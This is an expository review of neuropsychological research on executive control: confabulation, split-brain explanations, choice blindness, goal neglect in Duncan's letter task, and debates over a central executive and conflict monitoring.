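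If Schnider is right, the part that failed is a filter that works on every memory before the person can deliberate about it. The supervisor that Norman and Shallice described is too slow to do this. The filter still does monitoring, because it detects when a memory does not fit the present facts. A patient without it could reason perfectly well from the false premise that she is on duty.

Schnider supports this by saying that such patients did no worse on executive tests than other people with equally severe amnesia, but his 2012 study with Nahum is less clear. The groups scored similarly on verbal fluency and the Stroop test but differed on the Trail Making Test, in which a person first joins numbered circles in order and then alternates between numbers and letters. The difference was in the extra time taken for the second part, which measures how hard it is to switch. This measure did not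 help to distinguish the groups once Nahum and colleagues had accounted for the faces task and delayed recall. The groups also differed in delayed recall, so their amnesia was not equally severe. The study shows that the filter tasks predict this form of confabulation much better than executive tests do, but it does not show that the patients' executive abilities were intact.

Dalla Barba and La Corte find it hard to believe that the brain could verify a memory such as "last night I had dinner at a restaurant" in a fifth of a second. Schnider can reply that the filter only marks whether a memory belongs to the present and does not verify its content. It is harder to answer their other objection, that the picture task asks people to separate two runs less than an hour apart, while patients confuse the present with jobs they left years ago. Schnider also reports that the task may predict little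 among patients chosen for having the same disease, whatever the severity of their amnesia. Only a minority of people with a typical orbitofrontal injury go on confusing reality for long, he adds, and nearly all of them recover. Some other factor must therefore affect who falls ill, and another part of the brain may be able to take over the filtering.

### Habits, wishes and gaps

In one of Dalla Barba and La Corte's studies, fewer than 5 per cent of confabulations were bizarre, and in most, the patient mistook a habit for a single event. When a doctor asked CA, a 67-year-old woman, how her illness had begun, she said that her throat had been so sore that she couldn't go to school, and that her mother had called the doctor.

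One account attributes confabulation to a disturbance of temporal consciousness, the capacity to experience events as part of one's own past, present or future. On this account, single events leave fragile memory traces and repeated events leave sturdy ones. When the fragile traces are missing or out of reach, temporal consciousness works on the sturdy ones, and the patient experiences a routine as something that happened yesterday or will happen tomorrow. The group that proposed it tested the idea with a recognition task in which people had seen some items once and others four times. Patients who confabulated mistook repeated items for ones they had seen only once, while other amnesic patients did not.

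This account and Schnider's both predict that patients will act on old habits, so such behaviour does not distinguish the two. Damage to the hippocampus, a structure deep in the temporal lobe that is essential for remembering events, provides a sharper test. Dalla Barba and La Corte hold that the hippocampus produces temporal consciousness, and they predict that nobody who has lost it completely on both sides will confabulate. Schnider denies that severe hippocampal damage prevents confabulation, and has described a young lawyer with an inflamed brain who searched desperately for her files because she thought she was due in court. Dalla Barba and La Corte reply that the inflammation in her right hippocampus was only mild. McCormick and colleagues know of nothing equivalent to confabulation after hippocampal damage, which supports the prediction. But it is weak support for the theory, because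 any theory would expect someone who can hardly recall any scene from the past to have little material for confabulation.

Other researchers, notably Aikaterini Fotopoulou, have argued that wishes shape confabulation, since patients often describe a situation more pleasant than their own. The man who thought he had to bury his wife and daughter is an exception. In *No Influence of Positive Emotion on Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering*, Liverani, Manuel and colleagues (2016) gave 19 healthy people a version of the picture task with pleasant and neutral photographs. People recognised the pleasant ones slightly less well, but the electrical sign of the filter was about the same for both. This suggests that the filter does not let pleasant memories through more easily, but it leaves open whether wishes influence which memories come to mind. The pleasant pictures were also relaxing, so the study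 did not test strong feelings like those a patient may have about going home.

The oldest explanation, that patients invent answers to hide gaps in their memory, is outdated according to *Confabulations (II)*, a review of the theories. If it were right, patients should also invent answers when there is nothing to remember. Nahum and colleagues asked 25 patients 15 questions about people, places and things that do not exist, such as "Who is Princess Lolita?" Only five invented any answers, and patients who acted on false memories did not invent answers significantly more often than the rest. Dalla Barba and La Corte report that patients usually say they don't know when asked what they did on 13 March 1985, a question that healthy people cannot answer either.

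Nahum and colleagues think it may still explain some momentary confabulations, because patients who invented answers about Princess Lolita and the like also gave more false answers about their own lives. The correlation was 0.69, but it depends heavily on the man with the helicopter, who scored highest on both questionnaires. Among the other 14 patients who completed both, the published individual scores give a correlation of only about 0.30.

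### The split-brain interpreter

People also give false reasons for what they just did, even when they remember doing it. The most famous examples come from split-brain patients, whose surgeons cut the corpus callosum to stop epileptic seizures from spreading between the hemispheres. The neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga and his colleague Joseph LeDoux studied one such patient, a teenager known as P.S., in the 1970s.

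Their experiment relies on the brain's crossed wiring. When a person looks at a central point, whatever appears on one side of it goes first to the opposite hemisphere, which also mainly controls the hand on that side. With the corpus callosum cut, a picture on the left should therefore reach only the right hemisphere, which can point but usually cannot talk.

Gazzaniga and LeDoux briefly showed P.S. a snow scene on the left and a chicken's claw on the right. He then looked at other pictures, visible to both hemispheres, and pointed to the ones that went with what he had seen. He chose a shovel with his left hand and a chicken with his right, matching the snow and the claw respectively. When they asked him why, he said that the claw went with the chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

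Gazzaniga's interpretation is that the left hemisphere saw the left hand pointing at a shovel but had never seen the snow. When asked about the choice, it put together a reason from the claw, the chicken, the shovel and general knowledge about farms, and showed no sign of doubt. In other tests, the right hemisphere received a written command, which P.S. could follow because his right hemisphere understood some language. After the command "walk", a split-brain patient stood up and, when asked why, said he was going to get a Coke. Gazzaniga concluded that the left hemisphere contains an "interpreter", which constantly explains what the person does and feels, whether or not it has access to the causes.

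P.S. treated his left hand's choice of the shovel as his own, unlike someone with an anarchic hand. One likely reason is that his left hemisphere had no intention about shovels for the choice to conflict with. When an anarchic hand pushes away the cup its owner is trying to drink from, the movement conflicts with an intention the owner can report.

### A failed check or a missing cause?

Burgess and Shallice's account would attribute the error to a faulty check, but even a working check against the available facts would have accepted P.S.'s answer about the chicken shed. The answer fit everything available to his left hemisphere, and the fact that could have exposed the error was in his right hemisphere. HW, by contrast, had all the facts he needed to see that he could not have a 32-year-old child after four months of marriage.

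Still, missing information does not fully explain P.S.'s answer, because he could have said that he didn't know. A good monitor would detect that the answer had no basis, even if it could not detect that the answer was false. Split-brain patients can report ignorance in other circumstances, and when asked what appeared on the left, they often say that they saw nothing. To answer that question, they look for a picture and find none. A question about a reason may seem to require only something that makes sense of the action, which is nearly always available. On this reading, P.S. had a working check, but it tested whether his answer was coherent instead of whether he had evidence about the cause.

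Only a few dozen people worldwide have taken part in detailed split-brain research, and fewer still have a right hemisphere that can follow written commands. The best-known false reasons are single answers from a few of these people, so they show that such explanations occur but provide little evidence of how often.

More recent work has also questioned how completely the hemispheres are cut off from each other. Yair Pinto and colleagues (2017), in *Split brain: divided perception but undivided consciousness*, tested two patients with a fully severed corpus callosum. Both could detect something anywhere in view and identify it well above chance, whether they answered aloud or with either hand. But they could not compare a picture on the left with one on the right. Pinto and colleagues concluded that the operation had divided the patients' perception without creating two conscious minds. If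 a patient can name pictures on the left, his speaking hemisphere has more information about them than Gazzaniga's account assumes.

Lukas Volz, Gazzaniga and others replied that one hemisphere can pass hints to the other through the body, for example by a slight movement of the head or hand that the other notices. Some information may also cross through structures deeper in the brain. These routes would let patients answer simple questions without reuniting the hemispheres. In 2025 Tyler Santander, Michael Miller and colleagues found that about a centimetre of uncut fibres at the rear of the corpus callosum was enough to keep one patient's hemispheres working together almost normally. How much a split-brain patient's left hemisphere can find out therefore depends on the patient, the surgery and the kind of information. P.S.'s answer suggests that the snow scene did not reach his speech in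 time to be useful, but the old experiments cannot rule out that some information crossed.

### Choice blindness

Healthy people, whose hemispheres are connected, make similar mistakes. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who had compared four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right. When asked why, they talked about the quality of the stockings, and nobody mentioned the position.

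Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues found a way to be certain that a reason was false. In their 2005 experiment, 120 people looked at pairs of photographs of women and chose the face they found more attractive. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked why they had chosen it. On three of the 15 trials, he used a card trick to hand over the other photograph instead. Participants noticed no more than about a quarter of the swaps, and they did no better when the two faces looked quite different. When they missed a swap, they explained a choice they had not made. One man said he liked the woman's earrings, but the woman he had chosen wore none. Johansson and Hall call this choice blindness.

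They also compared the reasons people gave for real choices with those they gave for swapped ones, and found little difference in how detailed, emotional or confident the reasons were. A confident, detailed explanation is therefore no evidence that the speaker knows what caused the choice. The similarity does not prove that people also invented their reasons for real choices, since someone might know why they picked one face and still find something to praise in another.

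Politeness could explain some of the silence, since people may not want to accuse an experimenter of cheating, but it is unlikely to explain most of it. When Johansson and Hall questioned participants afterwards, most of those who had noticed nothing said they would certainly spot such a swap if someone tried it on them. In a later experiment by the same group, some people who had accepted a swapped face chose it over the original when they saw the pair again, so the false feedback had changed their preference.

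In choice blindness, people fail to notice that the photograph does not match their choice, which is a lapse of monitoring, and then give a reason that cannot be the cause of what they did. People with no known damage to their frontal lobes or corpus callosum give such reasons, so it is hard to attribute P.S.'s answer to damaged monitoring. His surgery made one particular cause unavailable to the part of his brain that speaks, but he was probably already inclined to supply a reason in such cases before the operation.

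## Goal neglect: knowing a rule and not acting on it

Goal neglect is a failure to act on a requirement that a person has understood and can still state. Duncan, Emslie and colleagues (1996) introduced the term in *Intelligence and the frontal lobe* and wrote that it is as though the requirement "slips the subject's mind". People with goal neglect have the facts they need, unlike P.S., who apparently lacked the one fact that would have corrected his explanation for choosing the shovel.

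Brenda Milner reported an early example in 1963. Some of her patients who kept sorting cards by the old rule could say that a response was wrong while they were making it. Duncan, in *The central executive component of working memory*, recounts two more. Luria asked patients to raise a hand when a light came on. When it did, a patient might say "I must raise my hand!" but not try to. Baddeley gave a patient scissors and string and asked him not to cut yet. The man started cutting at once and, when someone pointed out the mistake, carried on, saying, "Yes, I know I'm not to cut it."

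People also break rules because they have forgotten them, misunderstood them or decided to ignore them. An examiner can largely exclude forgetting and misunderstanding by asking the person to state the rule before and after the task. Refusal is harder to exclude, although someone who meant to defy the examiner would have little reason to agree with him while breaking the rule.

### The letter-and-digit task

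Such moments are too rare and unpredictable to study easily, so John Duncan and his colleagues in Cambridge designed a task to produce them more often. At the start of each trial, an instruction specifies whether to watch the left or right side. Then 13 pairs of letters or digits flash up side by side, one pair every 0.4 seconds, and the person reads out the letters on the specified side and ignores the digits. After the tenth pair, a plus or minus sign appears for a fifth of a second. A plus means "watch the right side from now on" and a minus means "watch the left". On half the trials, the person has to switch sides.

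The experimenters made sure people knew this rule. After a practice trial, they asked each person what the signs meant and repeated the explanation until the person answered correctly. Throughout the task, a piece of paper with the word PLUS lay on the table to the person's right and one with MINUS to the left.

Of 90 adults aged 29 to 47, 15 ignored the sign throughout the first block of 12 trials, and 14 of these stayed on the side where they started. All 15 stated the rule correctly at the end of the block.

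People tended to start following the rule early or not at all. Sixty passed the first four trials, which meant getting at least one trial with a switch and one without right. Of the 30 who failed, 14 passed the next four, and only one of the remaining 16 passed the last four. People who had used the sign rarely went back to ignoring it, which fits Norman and Shallice's view that an action needs supervision mainly while it is new.

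Duncan also tested seven patients with head injuries largely confined to the frontal lobes, a group of older adults, and a group who did a second task at the same time. The table shows how many people in each group failed throughout the first block, and how strongly failure correlated with errors on an intelligence test, Cattell's Culture Fair. The counts for the last two groups are calculated from Duncan's pass rates.

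| Group | People | Neglected the sign throughout the first block | Correlation with errors on the Culture Fair test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults aged 29–47 | 90 | 15 (17%) | 0.38 |
| Patients with frontal damage | 7 | 5 (71%) | Not reported |
| Adults aged 60–70 | 41 | 17 (41%) | 0.54 |
| Adults aged 40–50, with a second task | 38 | 8 (21%) | 0.56 |

Drawing attention to the sign helped. After the first block, the experimenters had all 90 adults in the main group repeat the rule. They also asked half of the group, after every trial, which sign had appeared, which side they had watched and whether they had been right. Seven of the 15 who had neglected the sign soon began to use it. In the third block, the experimenters also pointed out each error the older adults made and asked them to correct it. By the end of that block, everyone who had been failing was using the sign, so they had been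 able to follow the rule all along.

Duncan does not report whether the same feedback helped the seven patients. Baddeley's patient went on cutting the string after someone pointed out his error, so neglect in healthy people may not be just a milder form of what happens after frontal damage.

### Neglect and intelligence

The Culture Fair test uses puzzles made from simple shapes to measure fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. Among the 90 adults, almost everyone who scored more than one standard deviation below the population average neglected the sign, and nobody who scored more than one standard deviation above it did. The overall correlation was modest partly because few people had such extreme scores. In the older group, neglect had a correlation of only 0.05 with vocabulary but 0.39 with reading comprehension.

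Duncan's explanation is that the puzzles and the letter task both require people to turn new information into goals. In a typical puzzle, the right answer must fit one pattern in shape, another in length and a third in shading. Nobody tells people to look for these patterns, so they have to work out each requirement and keep to it. Duncan and colleagues go further and suggest that general intelligence largely reflects the control functions of the frontal lobes. Their evidence allows for other influences, since even a correlation of 0.56 accounts for only about 31 per cent of the variation in neglect.

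If Duncan is right, the normal IQ scores of some frontal patients depend partly on the choice of test. The Wechsler scale, the most popular in clinics, averages many varied subtests, each of which may be only weakly related to general intelligence. Duncan and Paul Burgess tested three patients with major frontal damage and obvious behavioural problems who scored 126, 130 and 128 on the Wechsler scale. On the Culture Fair test they scored 87, 109 and 99. Duncan and Burgess had picked these patients for their high Wechsler scores, so some drop on a second test was likely anyway, but an average drop of 30 points is large. The seven patients who did the letter task had not been selected this way, and they scored 11 points below healthy people of similar background and reading ability. EVR's high IQ therefore does not show that he would have done well on puzzles like those in the Culture Fair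 test.

### Six tasks and a shopping street

Some patients can follow one instruction at a time but go wrong when they have to organise several tasks for themselves. In *Deficits in strategy application following frontal lobe damage in man* (1991), Shallice and Burgess tested three people whose head injuries had damaged prefrontal structures. All three did well on tests of perception, language and intelligence, and two also did well on various tests meant to detect frontal damage.

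Shallice and Burgess then gave them two less structured tests. In the Six Elements test, a person has a limited time to work on six simple tasks while following rules. The tasks are open-ended, so the person has to decide when to switch between them. The Multiple Errands test took place in a shopping street near a London hospital. Some errands were as easy as buying a brown loaf, while others took several steps, such as gathering the information needed to send a postcard. The patients also had to follow rules, such as spending as little money as possible.

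All three had severe difficulties with both tests, although the individual tasks were fairly simple. They typically spent too long on one task, leaving less time for the others. In the street, they made two kinds of error, rule-breaking and inefficiency. For example, buying an expensive loaf when a cheaper one is on the same shelf would break the rule about money, while walking the length of the street twice to visit two neighbouring shops would be inefficient.

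Shallice and Burgess ruled out poor memory and lack of motivation as explanations. They argued that the patients had formed the right intentions but could not reactivate them after a delay without a cue from the situation. In the Six Elements test, for example, nothing on the desk shows that it is time to change tasks.

Two of the most common executive tests, card sorting and verbal fluency, can miss this problem. *Strategy application disorder* (Burgess, 2000) reports striking dissociations between these tests and multitasking tests. A clinician who relied on those two could send a patient home as recovered and learn of the problem only from the family.

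### What a structured test supplies

The Six Elements test removes much of the help that EVR's examiners may have given him. During card sorting, the examiner sets a single goal, prompts each response by handing over a card, and says whether the response was right. In the Six Elements test, the patient receives the rules at the start and must then, without help, choose between goals, decide when to switch and check the results.

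Outside supervision was enough to get all of Duncan's older adults to use the sign. In the third block, the letters, signs and rule stayed the same, but an experimenter checked each response and asked for corrections. The evidence from Shallice and Burgess's patients is less direct, because their good and bad scores came from different tests, which also differed in length and complexity. A stronger test would be to add prompts to the same open-ended task and see whether the same patients improved.

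Milner's patients show that an examiner's feedback is not always enough. The examiner told them after every card whether they were right, and some knew without being told. The examiner was doing the monitoring for them, but they still had to give up the old rule and find another, which requires control. A structured test therefore hides a deficit only if the examiner supplies the part of supervision that the patient has lost.

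### Too many instructions

Giving people too many rules at once might also cause neglect. *Goal neglect and knowledge chunking in the construction of novel behaviour* (Bhandari and Duncan, 2014) describes a 2008 experiment by Duncan and others that separated the number of rules people heard from the number they had to use. Participants saw two digits, each inside a coloured shape. If the shapes matched in colour or form, but not both, participants had to press a key on the side of the larger digit. Otherwise they had to do nothing.

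One group also learned to add the digits together whenever they appeared without shapes. The experimenters told this group, correctly, that the main part of the experiment would include no such trials. Both groups therefore did the same task, but the group with the extra instruction was much more likely to neglect a rule, for example by pressing a key when the shapes matched in both ways. Duncan and his colleagues concluded that people build a "task model" of limited capacity from the whole set of instructions. Rules compete for space in this model, and some become too weak to guide behaviour.

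Bhandari and Duncan found that the total number of rules matters less than this account implies. They gave 80 healthy people two-part tasks, such as one with a part about vehicles and a part about books. In the vehicle part, people had to touch a lower-case letter, or the dot below it if there was one. A harder version added two rules for finding the right letter among several pictures. On the less common trials, such as those with the dot, people were 92 per cent accurate when the extra rules belonged to the other part of the task, but 83 per cent accurate when they belonged to the same part, even though the total number of rules was the same. Extra instructions seem to do most harm when they are hard to separate from the rule a person needs.

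The extra rules did this harm even on trials that did not require them. When the experimenters showed only one picture, with nothing to search for, accuracy on the less common trials was not significantly better. People who went badly wrong were inconsistent at first, answering correctly about 40 per cent of the time on their earliest trials, then settled on a wrong rule over the next ten or so. In Norman and Shallice's terms, they were practising a schema for the wrong task, which ran without supervision once it was established.

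Forgetting explains only some of these failures. Everyone had recited the rules correctly before starting. In the first of the two experiments, there were 30 cases in which someone got at least half of the less common trials wrong, and people's descriptions of the rules afterwards explained only 9 of them.

### A weak goal, low motivation or a missed moment

Duncan proposes that possible goals compete to control behaviour. Some come from the surroundings and others from what a person is already trying to do, and the most important one should win. For example, someone cooking breakfast will stop if the cat brings in a live bird and lets it go. In goal neglect, the instruction is among the possible goals but carries too little weight to win. This explanation alone adds little to the observation that the person did not follow the instruction, so a test of the theory has to change the instruction's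 weight independently.

Duncan varied the order of the instructions for the group who had a second task, pressing a key whenever a dot appeared above or below the letters. When the experimenters explained the dots before the letter task, people missed an average of 3.2 of the early dots in the first block. When they explained the dots last, people missed an average of 6.6. Everyone could still state the rule about the dots. The order made no difference to neglect of the plus and minus signs, and Duncan notes that the result needs replication because the groups were small.

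The effect of order is also some evidence against low motivation, since people have no obvious reason to care less about a task because they heard about it second. Without that result, low motivation would be a serious rival explanation. An indifferent person might stay on one side to save effort and also do badly on the Culture Fair test, which would produce the correlation between the two. The improvement after feedback doesn't rule this out, because criticism might make an indifferent person try harder.

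Poor visibility is unlikely to explain most of the neglect in these experiments, although the sign in Duncan's experiment appeared only briefly in a fast stream of characters. In the second block, Duncan added large arrows pointing at the sign for half of the older adults and questioned the other half after each trial. Only six of the 17 who had been failing began to use the sign in that block. Bhandari and Duncan's participants had up to 20 seconds to respond and still neglected rules.

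Missing the moment for action better explains the Six Elements results. In Duncan's task, a sign appears but doesn't prompt the person to apply the rule, whereas in the Six Elements test the person must remember to switch without a sign. A timely reminder might help with either problem. It would be less likely to help Milner's patients, who knew they were wrong as they acted, or the patients Shallice and Cipolotti describe, who grasped a doctor's finger despite repeated instructions not to. Baddeley's patient cut the string even while reminding himself of the rule aloud.

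## Whether there is one supervisor or several

Some patients can recite a rule while breaking it, which suggests that the supervisor has parts that can fail separately. But people who do well on one executive test also tend to do well on others, as we would expect if there were a single supervisor. Some researchers doubt that the brain has any supervisor apart from the modules themselves.

### The homunculus objection

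Suppose a theorist says people resist a habit because a supervisor notices the problem and chooses a better action. Those are the abilities that needed explaining, and the theorist has only moved them from the person to the supervisor. Adding a second supervisor to direct the first would move them again, and the series would never end. Logie (2016), in *Retiring the central executive*, describes this as an infinite hierarchy of homunculi.

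The regress ends if the supervisor can be divided into simpler parts, and those into simpler parts still, until the parts need no intelligence. Baddeley, who treats the homunculus as a reminder of what needs explaining, took this approach. *Exploring the Central Executive* (Baddeley, 1996) proposed studying four of the executive's jobs separately: doing two tasks at once, switching between ways of searching memory, attending to one thing while ignoring another, and working with information in long-term memory. Baddeley (2011) hopes that theorists will eventually be able to do without the homunculus.

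Baddeley, Logie and others asked people to repeat back strings of digits while following a moving target with a stylus. They first set each task to the limit of what each person could manage when doing it on its own. Healthy adults, young and old, kept 80 to 85 per cent of their performance when they combined the tasks, while people with Alzheimer's disease lost around 40 per cent. If both tasks drew on a single pool of attention, and each used most of it, the healthy adults should have done far worse. Combining tasks therefore seems to be a specific ability, which Alzheimer's disease impairs but normal ageing does not.

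In another of Baddeley's experiments, people worked down a column of digits, adding 1 and subtracting 1 in turn. Alternating slowed them down. A demanding second task made alternating harder still, and repeating something aloud had almost as large an effect. The participants had been silently reminding themselves "plus, minus, plus", and the repetition blocked this inner speech. When the answer sheet showed the signs, the repetition no longer had an effect. So inner speech, which Baddeley had treated as a subordinate system, was performing part of the executive's function.

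Logie thinks that two decades of such work allow psychologists to drop the idea of a central executive. In his view, control might arise from many functions interacting across overlapping brain networks. The arithmetic experiment only partly supports him, because it does not explain how people came to adopt the silent chant.

### Energization, task setting and monitoring

In 2007, Donald Stuss and Michael Alexander published a paper whose title asks whether there is a dysexecutive syndrome. They argued that damage to different frontal regions disrupts different control processes, and that the evidence does not support a single, undivided supervisor. Stuss (2011), in *Functions of the Frontal Lobes*, states flatly that "There is no central executive." He describes three processes instead:

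- energization, the effort that gets a process going and sustains it when nothing in the situation triggers it strongly, which depends on the superior medial frontal cortex, high on the inner surface;
- task setting, which means working out and learning what response a situation calls for, and depends on the left lateral frontal cortex;
- monitoring, which means checking over time whether performance fits the task, and depends on the right lateral frontal cortex.

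Akinetic mutism, in which patients hardly move or speak, may be an extreme loss of energization. Stuss adds two further frontal functions. In one of them, the ventral medial and orbital cortex regulates emotion and behaviour. EVR's damage was in that region, so under this scheme all three control processes could have survived his operation.

Shallice, Stuss and colleagues (2008), in *Multiple effects of prefrontal lesions on task-switching*, looked for such differences in 41 patients with frontal damage and 38 healthy people. A red circle appeared in one of four panes of a square window. A cue told the person whether to report the circle's vertical position (upper or lower) or its horizontal position (left or right). Both tasks used the same two buttons, so a circle at the top right required one button for vertical position and the other for horizontal position. In some blocks the task stayed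 the same, and in others it could change on any trial. The switch cost is the extra time a person takes when the task has just changed. The table gives this cost when the cue came 1.5 seconds before the circle.

| Group | People | Switch cost | Errors when the task could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 38 | 128 ms | Comparison group |
| Superior medial damage | 10 | 433 ms | Possibly raised |
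| Left lateral damage | 11 | Not raised | More than double the healthy rate in the first half, nearly normal in the second |
| Right lateral damage | 6 | Not raised | No clear increase |
| Inferior medial damage | 14 | Not raised | Over three times the healthy rate with a short warning, over five times with a long one |

The superior medial group took 252 milliseconds longer than healthy people to respond even when the task never changed, and roughly a second longer when it could change. Once Shallice and colleagues expressed the switch cost as a proportion of response time, it no longer differed significantly from that of healthy people. A general shortage of energization therefore explains the result at least as well as a specific problem with switching. But these patients also had the largest injuries, averaging 4.7 per cent of the brain, compared with 1.1 to 2.3 per cent in the other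 groups, so some of their slowness may reflect how much tissue they had lost.

The left lateral group had trouble only while the tasks were new, which fits a problem with task setting. *Mapping task switching in frontal cortex through neuropsychological group studies* (2008), by the same team, gives a second example from an earlier reaction-time experiment, in which left lateral patients made too many errors in the first 100 trials and a normal number in the next 400.

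The study offers no support for monitoring in the right lateral cortex, though with only six patients it could easily have missed an effect. The evidence for such monitoring comes from other tasks. Healthy people get ready as a signal becomes due, and patients with right lateral damage do this less well. Studies have also linked the region to counting sounds and judging how much time has passed. These tasks all require keeping track of events, which is not quite the same as noticing one's own mistakes.

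In 2004, Adam Aron and colleagues had found something different in 36 frontal patients. Both the left and right frontal groups had raised switch costs, and when the warning was short, the right frontal group made nearly three times as many errors as healthy people on switch trials. Aron's team thought that the right frontal patients could not inhibit the wrong response. Shallice's team suggests that they may not have noticed that a switch was due, or that they had missed one. Either failure would produce the same errors. The two studies used different versions of the task, and few of Aron's patients had large medial injuries, which may be why his team found no superior medial effect.

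Task setting and monitoring are also hard to tell apart in practice. According to Stuss and Alexander, poor task setting should lead mainly to false alarms, and poor monitoring to errors of every kind. *Anterior attentional system efficacy in Parkinson's disease* found signs of both problems in patients with dementia and concluded that the two error patterns can occur together.

### The case for unity

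People who do well on one executive test tend to do well on others. Akira Miyake and colleagues analysed scores on a battery of tasks and found three abilities: shifting between tasks, updating what one has in mind, and inhibiting habitual responses. Basso, Bosio and colleagues (2025), in *Frontal Regions and Executive Function Testing*, describe the three as moderately correlated but separable. The correlation could come from a shared supervisor or from the tests themselves. *Characterizing cognitive aging in humans with links to animal models* points out that even a simple switching task may also require updating, monitoring and inhibition. Two tests that require some of the same processes will correlate whether or not one system directs them all.

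John Duncan bases his case for unity on brain scans as well as test scores. The scans show that a common set of regions becomes active when people do difficult tasks of many kinds. *Intra- and Inter-individual Variability of Executive Functions* lists these regions as the lateral and dorsomedial frontal cortex, the anterior insula (folded beneath the frontal and temporal lobes), and the intraparietal sulcus (a groove in the parietal lobe). Duncan calls them the multiple-demand network. In his account, they carry out a single process, fluid intelligence, which all the tests draw on.

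If he is right, patients should do no worse on executive tests than healthy people with the same fluid intelligence. *The relationship between executive functions and fluid intelligence in schizophrenia* (2014), by Roca, Manes and colleagues including Duncan, reports that this is true of frontal patients on card sorting, verbal fluency and the harder part of the Trail Making Test. *The relationship between executive functions and fluid intelligence in multiple sclerosis* reports the same for patients with that disease. But fluid intelligence did not explain their trouble recognising social blunders, and in studies of other patient groups it did not explain poor multitasking. The patients who failed the Six Elements test despite good intelligence scores therefore remain a problem for a fully unified account.

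Results from other frontal patients contradict Duncan's prediction even on standard tests. In *The Influence of Fluid Intelligence, Executive Functions and Premorbid Intelligence on Memory*, frontal patients still did worse than healthy people on verbal fluency and the Stroop test after the researchers adjusted for fluid intelligence. This adjustment may also make several deficits look like one. A test of fluid intelligence may itself need energization, task setting and monitoring, in which case adjusting for it would remove differences in all three.

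Large studies of people with damage to one side of the brain provide a sharper test. Cipolotti, Mole and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive control & the anterior cingulate cortex*, compared 47 patients with left frontal damage and 55 with right frontal damage. The left frontal group did worse on the Stroop test and on producing words that begin with "s". The right frontal group did worse on Raven's matrices, a pattern-completion test of fluid intelligence. A single resource cannot easily explain this double dissociation between the groups. But both groups scored below healthy people on all three tests, so their impairments differ in degree, and the tests may still have something in common.

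That common element seems to occupy less of the brain than Duncan's network. In *A right frontal network for analogical and deductive reasoning*, Mole, Ruffle and colleagues (2025) studied the same 247 patients and found that analogical reasoning, deductive reasoning and Raven's matrices all depended on a network in the right frontal lobe. Scans of healthy people show every area that is active during a task, including areas the task doesn't require, so a task that activates both sides of the brain may depend mainly on one.

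Even tests meant to measure the same executive ability, such as inhibition, can detect different deficits. In the second half of the Hayling test, people must finish a sentence with a word that makes no sense, such as "banana" after "He posted a letter without a". They have to suppress "stamp", much as they have to suppress reading the word in the Stroop test. Moore, Byrne and colleagues (2024), in *Hayling and stroop tests tap dissociable deficits and network-level neural correlates*, gave both tests to 66 people who had recently had a stroke. The two tests detected different deficits, and the broken connections linked with poor scores on each test barely overlapped. "Inhibition" may therefore be a name for several processes.

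Basso and colleagues raise the more basic question of whether executive tests detect frontal damage at all. They took 25 executive measures from 28 patients and found no significant difference between people with damage towards the front of the brain, the back, or both. However, only six patients had purely posterior damage, so the study could have missed all but very large differences. They also included only people with normal scores on Raven's matrices, which, if Duncan is right, would have excluded those with the worst executive deficits. Cipolotti's frontal patients did score lower on average than her posterior patients on the matrices, the Stroop test and word production, but a clinician cannot infer from one person's low score where the damage is.

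### How a monitor can work without a homunculus

In 2001 Matthew Botvinick and colleagues proposed a monitor that could detect trouble by multiplication alone, without intelligence. Their theory of conflict monitoring starts from the fact that two incompatible responses are often active at once. In the Stroop test, for example, the word "red" in green ink activates both "red" and "green". The monitor's signal is proportional to the product of the two activations. If they are 0.9 and 0.1, the product is 0.09. If both are 0.5, it is 0.25. The signal is strongest when the two responses are evenly matched, which is when extra control would be most useful.

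The signal then sets the level of control for the next trial. A simplified rule with invented numbers might be:

new control = 0.5 × current control + 2 × conflict

If control is at 0.4, a conflict of 0.09 lowers it slightly, to 0.38, while a conflict of 0.25 raises it to 0.70. The extra control strengthens the response that fits the instructions, as the supervisor's bias did in the example of the patient and the comb. No part of this loop has to understand the task. The theory predicts that conflict slows people less just after another trial with conflict, and experiments have found this pattern.

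The same mechanism can detect some errors. Someone who presses the wrong key in haste keeps processing what they saw, so the right response becomes active just after the wrong one. Both are briefly strong, so conflict is high. This could explain the error-related negativity, an electrical signal at the scalp very soon after a mistake, which most likely comes from the anterior cingulate cortex. In simulations by Yeung and colleagues (2004), conflict reproduced the timing of the signal.

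Conflict is a poor guide, however, when no other response competes strongly with the wrong one. With the supervisor's bias in place, the patient in the earlier example answered the examiner, and the two activations were 0.67 and 0.27, giving a conflict of 0.18. Without the bias, he combed his hair, and the activations were 0.53 and 0.13, giving a conflict of only 0.07. Conflict was lower when he did the wrong thing because the goal was too weakly active to compete. This may be why patients with utilization behaviour do not notice that anything is wrong.

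Cipolotti and colleagues believe that the theory brings the homunculus back, because neurons are connected to one another but do not observe one another, so talk of "detection" implies an inner spectator. This argument is weak. A unit that multiplies two inputs is connected to them like any other unit and can break while they go on working, which is all that a detector needs. They also object that two responses conflict, in the relevant sense, only in relation to a goal, so a useful signal would depend on knowledge that the controller is supposed to provide. The example of the comb supports this objection. Conflict monitoring can explain when control should increase once a goal is in place, but it does not explain where the goal comes from.

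They also question whether complex behaviour needs a separate controller at all. They note that large language models produce varied and extended dialogue, although nothing in the models' design resembles a discrete controller or a detector of the need for one. Sophisticated behaviour is therefore not in itself evidence of a controller. But how the brain produces such behaviour remains open, and the patients' selective failures still need an explanation.

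### Error signals and damage to the cingulate

Brain scans of healthy people suggest that monitoring and control happen in different brain regions. MacDonald, Cohen and colleagues, in *Dissociating the Role of the Dorsolateral Prefrontal and Anterior Cingulate Cortex*, used a version of the Stroop test that told people before each word whether to read it or name its colour. The left dorsolateral prefrontal cortex was more active while people prepared to name colours, which takes more control than reading. The anterior cingulate was more active when a word and its colour conflicted. Kerns, Cohen and colleagues (2004), in *Anterior Cingulate Conflict Monitoring and Adjustments in Control*, found that strong cingulate activity during conflict predicted more prefrontal activity and better-controlled behaviour on the next trial. The theory requires this order of events, but the order does not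 establish that the cingulate causes the adjustment.

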